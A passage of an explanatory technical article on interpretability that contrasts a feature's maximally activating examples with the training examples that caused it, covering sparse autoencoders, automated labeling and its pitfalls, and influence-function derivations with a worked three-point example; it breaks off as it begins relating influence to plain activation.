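# What activates a feature and what caused it: maximally activating examples versus causal training examples

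## Two questions about a feature

A feature of a neural network is a part of its internal activity that responds to a recognizable pattern in the input, such as mentions of a particular bridge. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, usually explain a feature by showing the inputs on which it is most active, called its top-activating (or maximally activating) examples. These show what the trained network responds to. A separate question is which training data made the feature form, and the training examples that answer it are called its causal training examples. The definitions allow the two lists to be nearly the same or to share nothing.

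### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is one position in that list.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. On this view, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many such combinations.

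A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding these directions. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, set it out in two steps. Write h for the n activations at one token. An encoder turns them into a much longer list of M numbers,

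f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from that list,

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec.

The matrices W and the vectors b are learned, and σ sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes both the gap between h and ĥ and the number of nonzero entries in f(h), so that only a few of the M entries are active at once. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space (one column of W_dec) and its own activation on each token.

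In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of its latents is strongly active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and inactive on most text.

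Templeton and colleagues call the dictionary entries "features". Lieberum and colleagues call them "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself supposedly represents, as do McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) in *Gemma Scope 2*. The distinction matters because a latent could be an imperfect copy of whatever the model represents. Here, though, "feature" covers neurons, latents and any other direction in activation space that responds to some pattern, since both questions apply equally well to all of them.

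### Making a list of top-activating examples

To find a feature's maximally activating examples, researchers run the trained model over every document in a chosen body of text, the search corpus, and record the feature's activation on each token. They take the highest value in each document, sort the documents by that value, and keep the top k. Templeton and colleagues rank their text this way and print representative passages from the top 20.

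The choice to rank snippets by their highest activation affects their order. Suppose a four-token snippet from a travel diary has activations of 0, 0, 9.2 and 0, and one from an article on bridges has 4.1, 3.8, 4.5 and 4.0. The diary ranks first by highest activation, 9.2 to 4.5, but the article ranks first by average activation, 4.1 to 2.3.

Most of the corpus does not activate a given latent. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for many individual latents, lists one in Gemma 2 2B whose activity makes superlatives such as "strongest" and "fairest" more likely as the next word. It is active on 0.042 percent of tokens. The site's search corpus for that latent is 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so about 1,300 tokens would activate it. Other latents have no activating examples to list. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE were inactive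 throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

Finding maximally activating examples for neurons works the same way, except that it doesn't require an SAE. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* released more than 14 million text snippets that strongly activate neurons in Meta's Llama 3 8B. In every case, the search happens after training and doesn't change the model's weights.

### The two questions in symbols

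Write θ for the trained model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a(x; θ) for the feature's highest activation on an input x. The first question is then:

For which x in the search corpus is a(x; θ) largest?

Here θ stays fixed and x varies. Any text can serve as x, including text that somebody wrote after the training run finished.

The second question needs more apparatus. Let D be the training set and θ(D) the parameters that training on D produces. Take one training example z out of D, train again from the start, and the result is a different set of parameters, θ(D without z). To compare the two models one also needs a number that measures the feature, and a natural choice is its average activation over some fixed probe inputs. Call this measurement function m(θ). The effect of z on the feature is

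Δ(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z)).

Here the inputs stay fixed and the parameters vary. There is no need to run z through the finished model, because z matters only through how training on it changed the weights. Δ(z) can also be negative, which would mean that the feature would be stronger if the model had not been trained on z. The first ranking has no negative values, because the activation of an SAE latent never goes below zero.

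This is a special case of a broader problem, data attribution. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines a training point's score as how much some behavior of interest changes when the point is given more or less weight in training. The behavior can be any differentiable function of the model's parameters, and one common choice is the model's loss (its prediction error) on a test set. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) propose using a component of the network instead, such as the activation of a neuron or an SAE latent on inputs that trigger it. They say that interpretability research can describe what a circuit (a group of components that jointly perform some task) computes, but lacks tools to find which data caused it to form.

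Three details of the second question are easy to skip over.

The effect of a training example z on a feature can depend partly on whether z is altered, removed or duplicated. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) examines how a prediction would change if an example were altered or removed, while Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* examines the effect of adding another copy. If z is the only document of its kind, removing it might eliminate the feature, while adding a second copy might have little effect.

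Another choice is whether to ask about single examples at all. Suppose D contains a thousand near-identical pages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Removing any one of them would probably change nothing measurable, so Δ would be near zero for each page, but removing all thousand might eliminate the bridge feature. The near-zero values therefore don't show that the pages had no part in forming the feature. For this reason, z often has to stand for a set of examples, and the effect of a set need not equal the sum of its members' effects.

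Finally, the same training set can produce different models, although the notation θ(D) suggests that it determines a single one. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can happen because the starting weights and the grouping of data into batches are random. Strictly, then, Δ(z) compares one distribution of training runs with another. Comparing only their averages may hide the effect of z. Suppose every run on D gives a feature of middling strength, while without z half the runs give a strong feature and half give none. The mean could be the same in both cases, even though z changed the results.

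The second question also takes far more compute to answer. A single pass over the search corpus is enough to answer the first question for every feature. Answering the second directly takes at least one full training run per example or set of examples, which Anthropic calls "prohibitively expensive" for large models. Researchers therefore often use influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight.

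The examples that most strongly activate a feature may differ from the training examples that caused it, just as the foods that trigger an allergy may differ from what caused the allergy. A bite from certain ticks can leave a person allergic to red meat. A doctor who tested that person's reactions to different foods would find beef and pork near the top of the list, but testing more foods would never reveal the tick bite.

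### Three senses of "caused"

Saying that some training examples caused a feature means that the feature would have developed differently without them. With the full training set, the feature's strength, m, stays near zero for a while, climbs, and levels off. Without those examples, m might never climb, in which case the feature would not exist without them. It might reach the same level some thousands of steps later, in which case the examples made the feature develop earlier. Or it might climb on schedule but level off lower, in which case they made the feature stronger.

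Finding the training examples a feature needs in order to form is different from finding examples that only make it form earlier. Someone who wants to keep the feature out of a model by filtering the training data has to remove the examples it needs. If they remove only the examples that made it form earlier, the feature will still form if training goes on long enough.

An effect on when a feature forms is easy to confuse with an effect on whether it forms, because researchers can't distinguish the two with a single measurement. Suppose a feature forms at step 1,000 with the full data and at step 1,500 without z. A researcher who compares the two models at step 1,200 finds the feature only in the model trained on the full data, and might report that z is necessary for it. A researcher who compares them at the end of training finds no difference, and might report that z is irrelevant. Both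 measurements are correct, but both conclusions are wrong, because z only makes the feature form earlier. When Chen and colleagues withheld selected data while attention heads of a certain kind were forming, the heads were suppressed or late, but their scores eventually reached levels comparable to those of models trained on extra copies of such data. This is evidence that the data affected timing, and some evidence against the claim that the heads would not exist without it.

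The line between "absent" and "weaker" depends partly on convention. These heads included induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Chen and colleagues score them on how well they do this, treat a score of about 0.1 as noise, and count a head as formed once it reaches a stable 0.4 to 0.5. A head that stalled at 0.3 would count as missing by that standard but as weak by a more lenient one. A claim about causes therefore needs a threshold and a time of measurement to be checkable.

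### Three bodies of data

Much of the confusion between the two questions comes from the word "dataset", which can mean the text that trained the model, the text that trained the SAE, or the text that somebody searched for top-activating examples. Here are the three datasets for some of the features above and for a second Gemma latent from Neuronpedia.

| Features | Model's training corpus | SAE's training corpus | Search corpus |
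|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | Anthropic's internal data, including chat dialogue for fine-tuning | Text similar to parts of the pretraining data; no chat dialogue, no images | The Pile (minus its "books3" part) and Common Crawl; hand-picked images, mainly from Wikimedia Commons |
| A latent in Gemma 2 2B (Lieberum and colleagues; Neuronpedia) | Google's training data for Gemma 2 | 4 billion tokens of text distributed like the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous model | 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from a version of the Pile |
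| Neurons in Llama 3 8B (*Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons*) | Meta's training data for Llama 3 | None | FineWeb-Edu |

The Pile, Common Crawl and FineWeb-Edu are public text collections that may well overlap with what the companies trained on. The search corpus may also overlap with the SAE's corpus. Templeton and colleagues refer in their main text to the top inputs "in our SAE dataset", and name the Pile and Common Crawl in their appendix. A top-activating document may therefore happen to be a training document, but the ranking doesn't depend on whether it is, so one would have to check the training set to know. Finding the document there would not show that it helped form the feature.

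A top-activating example need not belong to any of the training sets. The SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet was trained only on text, but its Golden Gate Bridge latent also activates on pictures of the bridge. Even a photograph taken after training could rank first.

Popular explanations tend to blur the difference between the examples that activate a feature and the examples that caused it. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, a beginner's guide from Google, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) write that a latent is usually labeled by looking at "the training data examples where the corresponding latent neuron activates". A newcomer could easily think these are the examples from which the model learned the concept.

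A latent's origin depends on the SAE's corpus as well as on the model's training data D. For the chat-tuned Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from public datasets, had the finished models write the replies, and continued training their SAEs on the result. Those replies could have shaped the latents but not the models that wrote them. Tracing a neuron's origin therefore involves only D, while tracing a latent's origin means finding both which data gave the model the direction and which data led the SAE to assign it a dictionary entry. An experimenter who retrains the model on D without z must also decide whether to interpret the new activations with the old dictionary or train a new one, in which the latent may have no obvious counterpart.

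## Observing activations: what the top examples show

If twenty excerpts all mention the same bridge, the obvious label for the latent is that bridge's name. Nobody can read the excerpts for millions of latents, so researchers use language models to read them and propose labels. Other text can show that a label is wrong, and researchers have tested labels in several ways.

### From excerpts to a label

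In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* established the method that later work followed. GPT-4 read excerpts marked with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

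In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a similar pipeline for SAE latents that many later studies use. They record each latent's activations over 10 million tokens of web text, then give 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked, and ask for the common pattern. One latent's excerpts included "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. To score a label, they give it to a language model with a different set of excerpts. In detection, the model predicts which excerpts activate the latent. In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens fit the label. Labeling a million latents would cost about $200, and scoring them by fuzzing would cost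 about $6,800.

The label depends on which excerpts the language model reads. A blog post from the research group EleutherAI gives the hypothetical example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" covers every activation but also fits a lot of text on which the latent is inactive, while "*stop* after *don't*" fits only text on which it is active but misses every "won't". Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from top-activating examples tend to be too narrow. They exclude inactive text well but miss many weaker activations. Labels written from excerpts across the whole range of activations were sometimes too broad to be informative.

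Newer protocols try to avoid both errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels a latent using up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of its nonzero activations, then tests the label on separate articles. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Ferrando have an AI agent propose competing labels and write prompts to test them. This produced better labels than a single attempt.

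A high score can still be misleading, because most text doesn't activate a given latent. Suppose a latent is active in one passage in 1,000, and a label fits 90 percent of the passages that activate it and 5 percent of the rest. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the label is right 92.5 percent of the time. In 100,000 ordinary passages, however, it would fit 90 active ones and 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the passages it fits would activate the latent. Harder test items help. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes passages on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active.

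The test items can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 GPT-2 latents. The software that builds these items marks more tokens in inactive excerpts (3.6 on average) than in active ones (1.9). Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and only checks whether an excerpt has the number of marks that inactive excerpts get. Averaged over active and inactive excerpts, the rule was 96.9 percent accurate, while the language models that read the label were 83.8 percent accurate. A score of 84 percent on these items is therefore weak evidence that a label is good. However, Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that published comparisons rank labels in the wrong order. Labels do carry some information. On text cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated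 at 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right labels, and at 0.01 when it had shuffled ones.

One can also test, without writing a label, whether the excerpts have anything in common. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a language model receives four excerpts that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out.

When a label passes tests like these, it supports the claim that the feature responds to the pattern, meaning that on text like the search corpus, the feature is active where the pattern occurs and mostly inactive elsewhere. This may not hold on other kinds of text.

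### The same neuron on different corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on about 625,000 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer that summarize it. They then compared the lists of top examples from the different sources.

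The top examples for neuron 221 had a clear but different pattern in each corpus. Among the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were historical statements that began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these corpora could have labeled the neuron confidently, but the label would have depended on the corpus.

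To find out how common this is, the team asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or a random sample. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80 percent) but for 4 of 29 random samples (14 percent). Across the four corpora, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

The annotators also judged top examples for 33 random directions in BERT's activation space, and both found a pattern for 27 of them (82 percent). The researchers drew these directions after training, so training had not favored them, but their top examples looked as meaningful as those of the neurons.

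Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mostly by geometry. Sentences from the four corpora lie in largely separate regions of activation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell the corpora apart with high accuracy. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction come from one edge of a region and resemble each other. Similarly, most people in the villages at the northern tip of Italy speak German, and many people at the northern tip of Finland speak Sámi, but "north" doesn't mean either "German-speaking" or "Sámi-speaking". Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, who differed widely in how often they found one.

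The same experiments give some evidence of directions with a stable meaning. Within a single corpus, for 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This held in all four corpora for only 1.9 percent of pairs, but that is still far above chance.

These results concern whole-sentence activations in an old model, and SAE latents may be more stable. Paulo and colleagues found that label scores changed little when they used text other than the SAE's training data. But the choice of corpus affected which latents had any examples. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent were never active in 10 million tokens of one web corpus, compared with 1 percent in a version of the Pile.

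### Which part of the input drives the activation

A list of top-activating examples usually highlights where in each input the activation peaks. Networks move information between positions, so what triggered the activation may be elsewhere in the input.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied this in CLIP, an image model that divides a picture into small square patches and computes activations for each. One latent, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background. They used an attribution method, which works backward through the network to estimate how much each input patch contributed to the activation, and found that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture contributed most. According to Han and colleagues, the latent is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

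A test of the attributions started from a blank image, restored one patch at a time, and measured how quickly the latent's activation recovered. Restoring the patches with the highest attributions first recovered the activation much faster than restoring the most active patches first. This held across layers, with a modest gain even for latents that peak in the expected place.

For most latents, looking at the peak is good enough. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and found few mismatches before layer 9. Mismatches were most common in layer 22, at about 14 percent. They call these judgments subjective. They also did not test language models, where a latent could similarly peak on a period because of a word earlier in the sentence.

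"Cause" has a narrower meaning here than in the question about training. Han and colleagues keep the weights fixed and ask which parts of one input produce the activation. Even a perfect answer would explain only why the latent is active on this picture, not why the model has such a latent.

### What the feature does downstream

Top-activating examples also don't show what a feature does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. The neuron might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the top examples would look the same in both cases.

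In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured what activates latents in Gemma 2 separately from how those latents affect the model's output. They found the output words that each latent's direction promotes. A latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are among those words. Its output score is how much increasing the latent's activation raises the model's probability of producing them. Few latents scored high on both. One in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but increasing it had no useful effect and at high settings made the model repeat "school". One in layer 22 had an input score of zero, yet increasing it led to fluent sentences about hair. Steering worked two to three times as well after the researchers discarded latents with low output scores.

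Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The label based on its activating examples got a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5.

The labels can fail to describe a neuron's function. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used interventions to audit OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 neurons. If a neuron represents years, for example, replacing its activation with the value from a sentence about another year should change the model's behavior accordingly. The paper found that even the most confident labels had high error rates as descriptions of what neurons respond to, and little or no success in predicting the effects of interventions.

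Researchers also use activations to choose which features to study. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, compares activations on examples with and without some property, picks the features that differ most, and steers the model with them. The comparison ranks features for a given behavior, while a top-activating list ranks inputs for a given feature. Both rankings come from observation alone. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests whether rankings of this kind predict the effects of interventions.

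In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An observational method ranked the latents for this task. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability, but setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen. Two activations, h₁ and h₂, are always equal on natural text, and the model's output depends only on h₂. h₁ therefore predicts the output perfectly, but changing h₁ alone does not affect it. More text of the same kind would not reveal this, because the two activations would be equal there too. Guo and colleagues prove a general version: if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on natural inputs, observations alone do not determine the size or even the sign of its effect.

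Gradients can supply the missing information because they measure how the output would respond to a small change. Guo and colleagues set single latents to zero in four models and looked at the cases where this changed the output. Gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of these cases, while a linear prediction from observed activations was correct in 17 to 35 percent. The linear prediction scored below 50 percent partly because it used only the last token, so it was zero for any latent inactive there, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The study covers one layer per model and eleven simple tasks, and the researchers picked the Turkish example after seeing the aggregate results. Gradients became unreliable for large interventions.

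### Labels for networks that learned nothing

A good label may seem to show that the model learned the concept from its training data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by labeling latents from random networks. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose makers also released the weights from before the first training step. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

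- the trained model;
- the model before training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
- the same, but with the original embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens on their way into and out of the model);
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that the same word looks different each time.

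Heap and colleagues trained all the SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. In every other version, a word such as "bridge" enters the network as the same vector each time, and the random layers turn it into other vectors that are still fairly consistent. An SAE can then assign a latent to it, whose top-activating examples all contain "bridge". Heap and colleagues make a related point with a simple model. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a long list of possible ingredients, of which only a few are present at once, the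 columns of D are their directions, and ε is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε,

which has the same few ingredients, each with a new direction. The matrix doesn't need to have learned anything for this structure to survive. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments with these, the structure seemed to survive or even become clearer.

No training example affected the untrained model's weights, so removing an example z gives Δ(z) = 0 for every z. The model's latents nevertheless have top-activating examples and often good labels. Data did shape the SAE, which was trained on the network's activations over real text. A feature can therefore have a convincing list of top examples and a high-scoring label without having any causal training examples in the language model's training set.

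Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture learned information in trained models, even though average label scores fail to show it. They also found a difference not reflected in the scores. Latents in random networks tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens, while in trained networks activations spread over more distinct tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. However, this spread is only a rough measure of abstraction, and the study covers one family of models and one text collection. Earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of chess-playing models found clear differences between trained and random networks.

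In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained models but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, every dictionary direction had to stay within 37 degrees of its random starting point. These SAEs got an average label score of 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. The restriction was fairly loose, and the encoder could learn freely. But Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, and in the more realistic of two settings, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them. A latent with a good label may therefore not match anything the model itself represents, and repeated SAE runs on the same activations can also produce different latents. In such cases, asking which data made the model form "this feature" wrongly assumes that the model formed it.

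### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which study a layer's activations in isolation tend to find features that describe the statistics of the activations, and that these features may differ from the ones the model uses in its computations.

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, that lie on a complicated curve in all the available data, but the model never uses this relationship. The curve will still appear in its activations because the inputs lie on it. Real text has far more structure than any model can use, so much of what shows up in activations could be structure the model doesn't use.

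*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* also describes cases where the model does use the information, but in a different form from the one the latents suggest. Suppose later layers use color and shape separately, and the inputs are red or blue squares and circles. An SAE with four latents could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active at a time. Since training rewards few active latents, it will instead learn "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", with one active at a time. The top-activating examples for each latent would all show the same combination of color and shape, although the model never uses the combinations.

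Several readers of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* defended the usual methods. One pointed out that interventions can separate the two kinds of feature, because if changing a feature alters the output as expected, the model probably uses it. The authors replied that this is some evidence, but that a direction merely close to the real feature could pass the same test. Another reader argued that "red square" and "red circle" together contain everything the model knows about red, so an SAE that finds them has translated the model's concepts into human terms at a different level of detail. The authors replied that the same argument would defend plain neurons, because every feature is some combination of neurons, and that finding the right combinations is the whole task. They agreed that theirs was "not a knockdown argument".

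Interventions do seem to answer the most damaging form of the objection, that the model ignores the pattern altogether, because removing an ignored pattern should leave the output unchanged. They are less able to show whether the model uses "red square" as one feature or "red" and "square" separately. That difference matters for tracing a feature to its training data, because the model may have learned about red and about squares from different examples, and a search for the origin of "red square" would mix them together.

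### From a list to a claim

A list of top-activating examples shows what a feature responds to most strongly in one corpus, so a claim based on the list needs to name that corpus. For example, "Neuron 221 is most active on questions about song meanings" is true of the Quora questions but false as a general statement. Extending the claim requires searching other corpora and checking weaker activations as well as the strongest.

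A researcher can use a latent's top examples to form hypotheses about what it does. If the examples all come just before words about reputation, the researcher might guess that the latent promotes such words, and could test this by increasing the latent's activation or setting it to zero.

We can conclude much less from the list about which training examples caused the feature. The effect of a training example z, Δ(z), depends partly on the weights that training would have produced without z, and we can't find those by searching with the finished model. A bridge feature that formed from a single page could be nearly identical to one that formed from a thousand similar pages and have the same top-activating examples, but removing one page would probably affect only the first feature.

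The list can still be indirect evidence that training on some kind of data mattered. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on both the bridge's name and photographs of it. A random network would be unlikely to give the two similar activations, so the model almost certainly learned the connection from data. A latent that is active only on the token "bridge" is much weaker evidence, since an untrained network could have one too. Training an SAE on activations from the model at its initial weights would help distinguish these two kinds of latent. But even for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the list doesn't show which documents or images taught the model the connection, or whether the top-activating examples were among them.

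## Tracing a feature's activation to training data by gradients

Influence functions estimate a training example's effect on a feature without retraining, using only the trained model and its gradients. They estimate how the feature's activation would change from its value in the trained model if the example had slightly more weight. The estimate can therefore be accurate and still miss the examples that made the feature form.

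### Deriving the influence function

Write L(z, θ) for the model's loss on a training example z, and suppose that training finds the parameters θ that minimize the total loss over the training set. Now give z some extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε = 1 adds a second copy of z, and ε = −1 removes z. The best parameters now depend on ε, so call them θ(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, which means

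Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every ε near zero, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε must be zero too. At ε = 0, that gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

By the chain rule, any differentiable quantity m(θ) then changes at the rate −∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) gives the same derivation using the average loss instead of the total. This changes only the scale, so removing one of N training examples means setting ε = −1/N.

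*Concept Influence* and Chen and colleagues take m to be the activity of a feature or another component. Write a(θ) for a feature's average activation on some fixed probe inputs. The influence of z on the feature is then

I(z) = −∇a(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ) has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. If the model already predicts z perfectly, this gradient is zero.
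- H⁻¹ turns that push into a movement. Where the total loss curves steeply, a small movement would already make the model worse on other data, so the parameters barely move. Where the loss is nearly flat, they move a long way.
- ∇a(θ) gives the effect of each parameter on the feature's activation.

A positive I(z) means that giving z more weight would raise the activation and removing z would lower it. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1, so the formula predicts that removal changes the activation by −I(z). I(z) therefore estimates Δ(z), the activation with z in the training set minus the activation without it.

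The sign of the score differs between papers. When m is a test loss, a helpful example has a negative score because it lowers the loss, but Hong and colleagues reverse the sign so that helpful examples score positive. *Concept Influence* drops the minus sign when it replaces the test loss with a concept. Anyone using published scores should therefore check whether the highest or lowest scores belong to the examples that strengthen the feature.

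### A three-point example

Take a model with one parameter, w, and one feature, whose activation a(x) = wx is also the model's prediction. The training set has three points, written as (input, target): A = (3, 3), B = (1, 2) and C = (1, 0). With the loss ½(wx − y)², the best fit is

w = (3·3 + 1·2 + 1·0) / (3² + 1² + 1²) = 11/11 = 1.

The Hessian is the denominator, 11. For a probe input of 1, the measured activation is w, and its gradient with respect to w is 1. The influence of each training point (x, y) is then −(wx − y)x/11.

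| Point | Activation | Loss gradient | Influence | w after exact removal | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B = (1, 2) | 1 | −1 | +1/11 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| C = (1, 0) | 1 | +1 | −1/11 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Example A activates the feature most but has no influence, because the model already predicts its target exactly. B and C activate the feature equally but have opposite influence, because B's target is above the model's prediction and C's is below it.

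The influence estimates are close to the exact effects of removing one point, 0.091 against 0.1. But they fail when A and B are both removed, which leaves only C and makes w fall to 0. Adding the two influence scores would predict a fall of only 0.091, and adding the two exact single-point effects would predict 0.1.

This is because A holds w in place even though it doesn't push it. A contributes 9 of the 11 units of curvature. Removing A alone leaves w at 1, because B and C pull equally hard in opposite directions, but if B is removed as well, nothing balances C and w moves.

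### Approximating the curvature

For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. H also might not have an inverse, since a neural network's loss is often flat or curved downward in some directions.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) replaces H, which has no inverse, with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. This curvature is never negative for the usual losses. The damping term λI adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, which makes the matrix invertible.

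They make G manageable with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It starts from an older method, K-FAC, which makes two simplifying assumptions. First, K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. Second, it assumes that within a layer, the inputs to the weights, u, and the gradient at their outputs, g, are statistically independent. The gradient for the whole weight matrix at one token is g uᵀ, so under this assumption K-FAC needs only two averages, E[uuᵀ] and E[ggᵀ]. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means storing 2 million numbers instead of a trillion.

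Pairing each eigenvector of one small matrix with each eigenvector of the other gives a million directions in the layer's weight space. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction by multiplying the two corresponding eigenvalues. EK-FAC uses the same directions but measures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient. To apply the inverse, a program expresses ∇a in these directions, divides each component by the measured curvature plus λ, and converts the result back to the original coordinates.

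It's not clear how much EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction helps in language models. Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues accounted for most of the error. But Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw no clear improvement from the correction in GPT-2-style language models, and used plain K-FAC for their main results.

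Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters. To save work, a program computes (G + λI)⁻¹∇a once for each feature, then takes its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Calculating those gradients for the whole corpus would still take about as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of it.

One of their shortcuts was to keep only the 10,000 passages with the most word overlap with the query. They warn that this hides influential passages that share few words with it. Keeping only the documents that activate the feature would be a similar shortcut, but a worse one for comparing top-activating examples with causal ones, because it would force the two lists to overlap.

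### From influence to plain activation

*Concept Influence* simplifies the influence formula step by step to derive two scores that take much less compute. The second is just the feature's activation on the training example, so the derivation shows what ranking examples by activation leaves out.

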